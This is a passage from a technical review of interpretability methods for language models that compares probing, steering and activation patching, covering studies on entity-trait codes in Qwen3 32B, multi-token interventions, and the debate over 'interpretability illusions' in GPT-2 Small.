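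*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) also found that the best direction for detecting a concept wasn't the best for steering. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, steering worked better with directions closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. But as the two-feature model showed, the difference of means also picks up template cues, so a researcher who steers with it may change a cue along with the concept.

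### Two entities on one token

In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the tokens about Bob could encode Alice's trait as well as his own. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for this in Qwen3 32B. They used 10,000 prompts, each describing eight characters in four sentences apiece. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the descriptions, each implying one of 15 traits, such as patience or honesty. The researchers recorded the activation at each sentence's full stop.

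An ordinary probe has one set of weights for each trait, so it may miss a trait that the model encodes differently on Alice's tokens and on Bob's. Bogdan and Lindsey instead trained four linear classifiers, which they call slots, and a router for each character. To predict Alice's trait from one of Bob's tokens, the probe works as follows:

1. Each classifier gives every trait a score.
2. Alice's router uses the same activation to compute four weights that add up to 1.
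3. The probe averages the classifiers' scores using these weights and converts the result into probabilities.

The researchers trained the classifiers and routers together without specifying what each classifier should do. One classifier specialised in the character whose description the model was reading, and another in the previous character. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the two codes use largely separate directions.

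Accuracy on test prompts was 29.7% with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. We can check whether these figures fit the idea of two codes. Each test asks for one character's trait during that character's description or a later one, which gives 36 combinations. The character is the current one in 8 of these and the previous one in 7. A probe that always identified the current character's trait and guessed the rest would score 27%. One that also always identified the previous character's trait would score 46%. The second classifier raised accuracy by 17.3 points, which is close to this 19-point difference.

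Bogdan and Lindsey split the data by prompt and don't mention reserving any descriptions for testing. They filled 80,000 places from a pool of descriptions, so the same descriptions very probably occur in both training and test prompts. The probe could therefore predict a trait from the wording of descriptions it was trained on. This doesn't undermine the evidence for two codes, because the previous description would still have to leave a readable trace, but that trace could be of the wording rather than the trait. Reserving some descriptions of each trait for testing would help to separate the two.

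The layout is also regular, since the previous character's description is always the preceding block of four sentences. The same two codes appeared in conversations where the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, but the clean structure broke down when a turn described several characters. The authors write that this "raises questions about how generalizable these organizational principles are".

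### What the model uses the previous-entity code for

Each of the four experiments had 200 trials and used lists of six characters with one trait each, including "Alice is tall. Bob is cool. Carol is funny. David is brave".

| Question | Change | Effect of changing the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Patching | Shifts the answer |
| Do any adjacent characters have opposite traits? | Steering | Makes "yes" more likely |
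| Is anyone tall? | Patching | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Patching | None |

For the first question, the researchers ran a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so David came after Alice. They copied the activations from Bob's and David's sentences into the original run. These sentences are identical in both lists, so their activations could differ only in what they carried from earlier text. The model's preference shifted from Bob to David.

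Patching would not have isolated the previous trait in the second experiment. If Alice is "uncool" in the other list, the activation at Bob's "cool" may already encode that the two traits conflict, and patching would copy that too. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore averaged the activations at trait words that followed "uncool" and subtracted the average for those that followed "tall". Adding this vector at "cool" made the model more likely to report a conflict, and subtracting it made the model less likely to do so.

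For the last two questions, patching Alice's own tokens changed the answer, but patching those of the next character, Bob, did not. Changing the same kind of token worked for the first two questions, so the intervention was not simply too weak. As with Merin's copied digit, a probe can decode information at a token where the model does not seem to use it. But Alice's own tokens were always available, so the copy on Bob's tokens might still serve as a backup. Testing this would require blocking the model's attention to Alice's tokens and repeating the experiment.

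None of the experiments changes activations along the probe's directions. Three of them copy whole tokens, and the steering vectors are averages from new lists. They show that a token carries usable information about the previous character, but not that the model reads it through the code the probe found. Switching from long descriptions to short lists is still useful, because the effects can't depend on the wording of the descriptions.

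Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that encourage a model to attach two facts to one word: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3 32B did barely better than chance when asked to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares". Even 75% accuracy would not be a success, since a model could reach it by retaining one fact for each object and guessing the other. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered most consistently.

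Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better when the shared word came first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". Both results fit the idea that two facts on one token are hard to retrieve. But sentences that put the shared object last are less common than either alternative, so unfamiliar grammar could explain some of the errors. The experiment measured only answers, so it doesn't show how the stronger models succeed.

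### One position or many

A researcher who changes the activation at only one token can miss information that the model stores across several. In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, presented at ICLR, Cheng and Zhang (2026) gave Llama 3.2 3B five examples of a task, such as turning "cat" into "CAT", followed by a new input. From layer 4 onwards, a probe at the last token of the examples identified which of eight tasks the prompt contained, with 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activation at that token with the average from another task's prompts, but doing this at any of the 28 layers did not make the model switch tasks.

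The perfect probe score is weak evidence on its own, because the text of the examples is almost enough to identify the task. One task produces capital letters, another a digit, and another "positive" or "negative".

When Cheng and Zhang instead replaced the activations at all the example tokens at layer 8, the model switched from repeating a word to capitalising it in 96% of 50 trials. Replacing only the examples' outputs worked in 94%, and replacing only their inputs worked in none. They also varied the number of output tokens replaced in three pairs of tasks. Replacing seven tokens gave 1% transfer, ten gave 10%, and all of them, about 19, gave 90%. The failure at a single token was therefore not evidence that the model doesn't use the decoded information. The model doesn't seem to follow a simple majority of tokens, since ten of 19 would then have been enough.

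The 96% comes from one favourable pair of tasks. The average over all 56 ordered pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%. Seven others had little chance of success, because they required the model to double a number when the input was a word or a series of letters.

Capitalising also failed to transfer to prompts that differed only in having a full stop after each output. Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model encodes an output template rather than an abstract task. But the extra full stop may have shifted the later tokens, so activations copied by position ended up in the wrong places. In a control, shuffling the positions lowered transfer from 95% to 55%. Misalignment is less likely to explain why transfer also failed between prompts that call for "5" and prompts that call for "five".

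### Dormant pathways

A successful patch can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network with one input x, three hidden units and one output:

h = (x, 0, x)  
output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies x to the output through h₃. The unit h₁ carries x but can't affect the output. The unit h₂ can affect the output but is 0 for every x. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry the input, but the patch changed the output only by using the difference in h₁ to activate h₂.

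Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. If a text says that Mary and John went shopping and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the next word should be "Mary". They trained one direction to switch the model's preference to "John" by altering its information about name order. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

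| What they patched | Inside one MLP layer | Full activation after that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| Learned direction, without the part that relevant later components can't read | 14% | 128% |

An MLP layer processes each token separately. In this one, most of the direction's effect depended on a part that could not affect the output by itself. Testing on held-out names, objects, places and templates did not expose the problem. The direction in the full activation passed the same check, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success.

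In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed codes. They argue that the check would reject even h₃ in the small network. Removing the part of h₃'s direction (0, 0, 1) that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this new direction raises the output only from 1 to 1.8.

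That figure depends on using the shortened vector. If we restore its length to 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5. But the same happens with the misleading direction, because only one direction affects this network's output. The check therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the misleading one here, though it can in GPT-2, where the MLP layer has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues' other objections concern the experiments. The direction inside the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that one component can contribute substantially without changing the answer on its own. Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, on factual knowledge, for training and testing each direction on a single pair of facts. This objection is sound, but it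 doesn't apply to the sentences about names. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote Wu and colleagues' reply, later co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a general check. It proves that when we divide an activation into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. In the small network, patches along (1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) change the output by 4, −4 and 4, for a total of 4. The first two effects normally cancel. If the effects also approximately add up in GPT-2's MLP layer, the rest of the activation must contribute about −55%.

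Tanyel and Ayvaz found that learned directions often had a larger effect than a whole patch at the same place. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from maximizing the probability of the intended answer to matching the effect of changing the whole input. A larger effect is therefore not stronger evidence that the direction carries the concept. Even the successful direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the whole patch, at 141% compared with 124%. Bogdan and Lindsey's patches largely avoid this problem because they copy whole tokens, but their steering experiment does not.

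### Interventions on held-out templates

Even when a model uses a direction, an intervention on the original template may not show what the direction encodes. Suppose we find a direction by subtracting the average activation at workplaces from the average at birthplaces in sentences such as "Eric was born in Paris and works in Rome". We then subtract the direction from the activation at "Paris", add it to the activation at "Rome" and ask where Eric was born. The answer should change to Rome if the direction encodes birthplaces, but also if it encodes "mentioned first" and the model uses the order of the cities to find the answer.

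The two explanations lead to different predictions for "Eric works in Rome and was born in Paris". We again subtract the direction at Paris and add it at Rome. Rome already comes first in this sentence, so if the direction encodes order, the edit would leave the answer unchanged.

| What the direction encodes | Answer when the birthplace comes first | Answer when the birthplace comes second |
|---|---|---|
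| Birthplace | Rome | Rome |
| Order of mention | Rome | Paris |

In both cases, the structure belongs to the model in the sense that the model uses it, but testing on the original template does not determine which structure it is. Steering along the grid had the same problem, as did patching on two-pair texts before *Mixing Mechanisms* used longer lists. Rearranging the facts, as Zhou did, is one way to identify the structure.

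A full test would divide the templates into three groups, as in Shu's design: one for finding a direction, one for choosing the layer and strength, and one for measuring the effect. If the effect persists in the third group, the model uses a code that these templates share. If it disappears, the possible reasons include those for a probe that fails to transfer. The researcher should also change several positions at once before concluding that the model doesn't use the information. The test still needs random directions and whole patches as comparisons, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 also worked on new templates.

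For the previous-entity code, researchers could apply the steering vectors from the short lists to longer texts in which several characters share a turn. If the vectors still affected whether the model reported a conflict, the model would be using a similar code where the probe no longer found a clean one.
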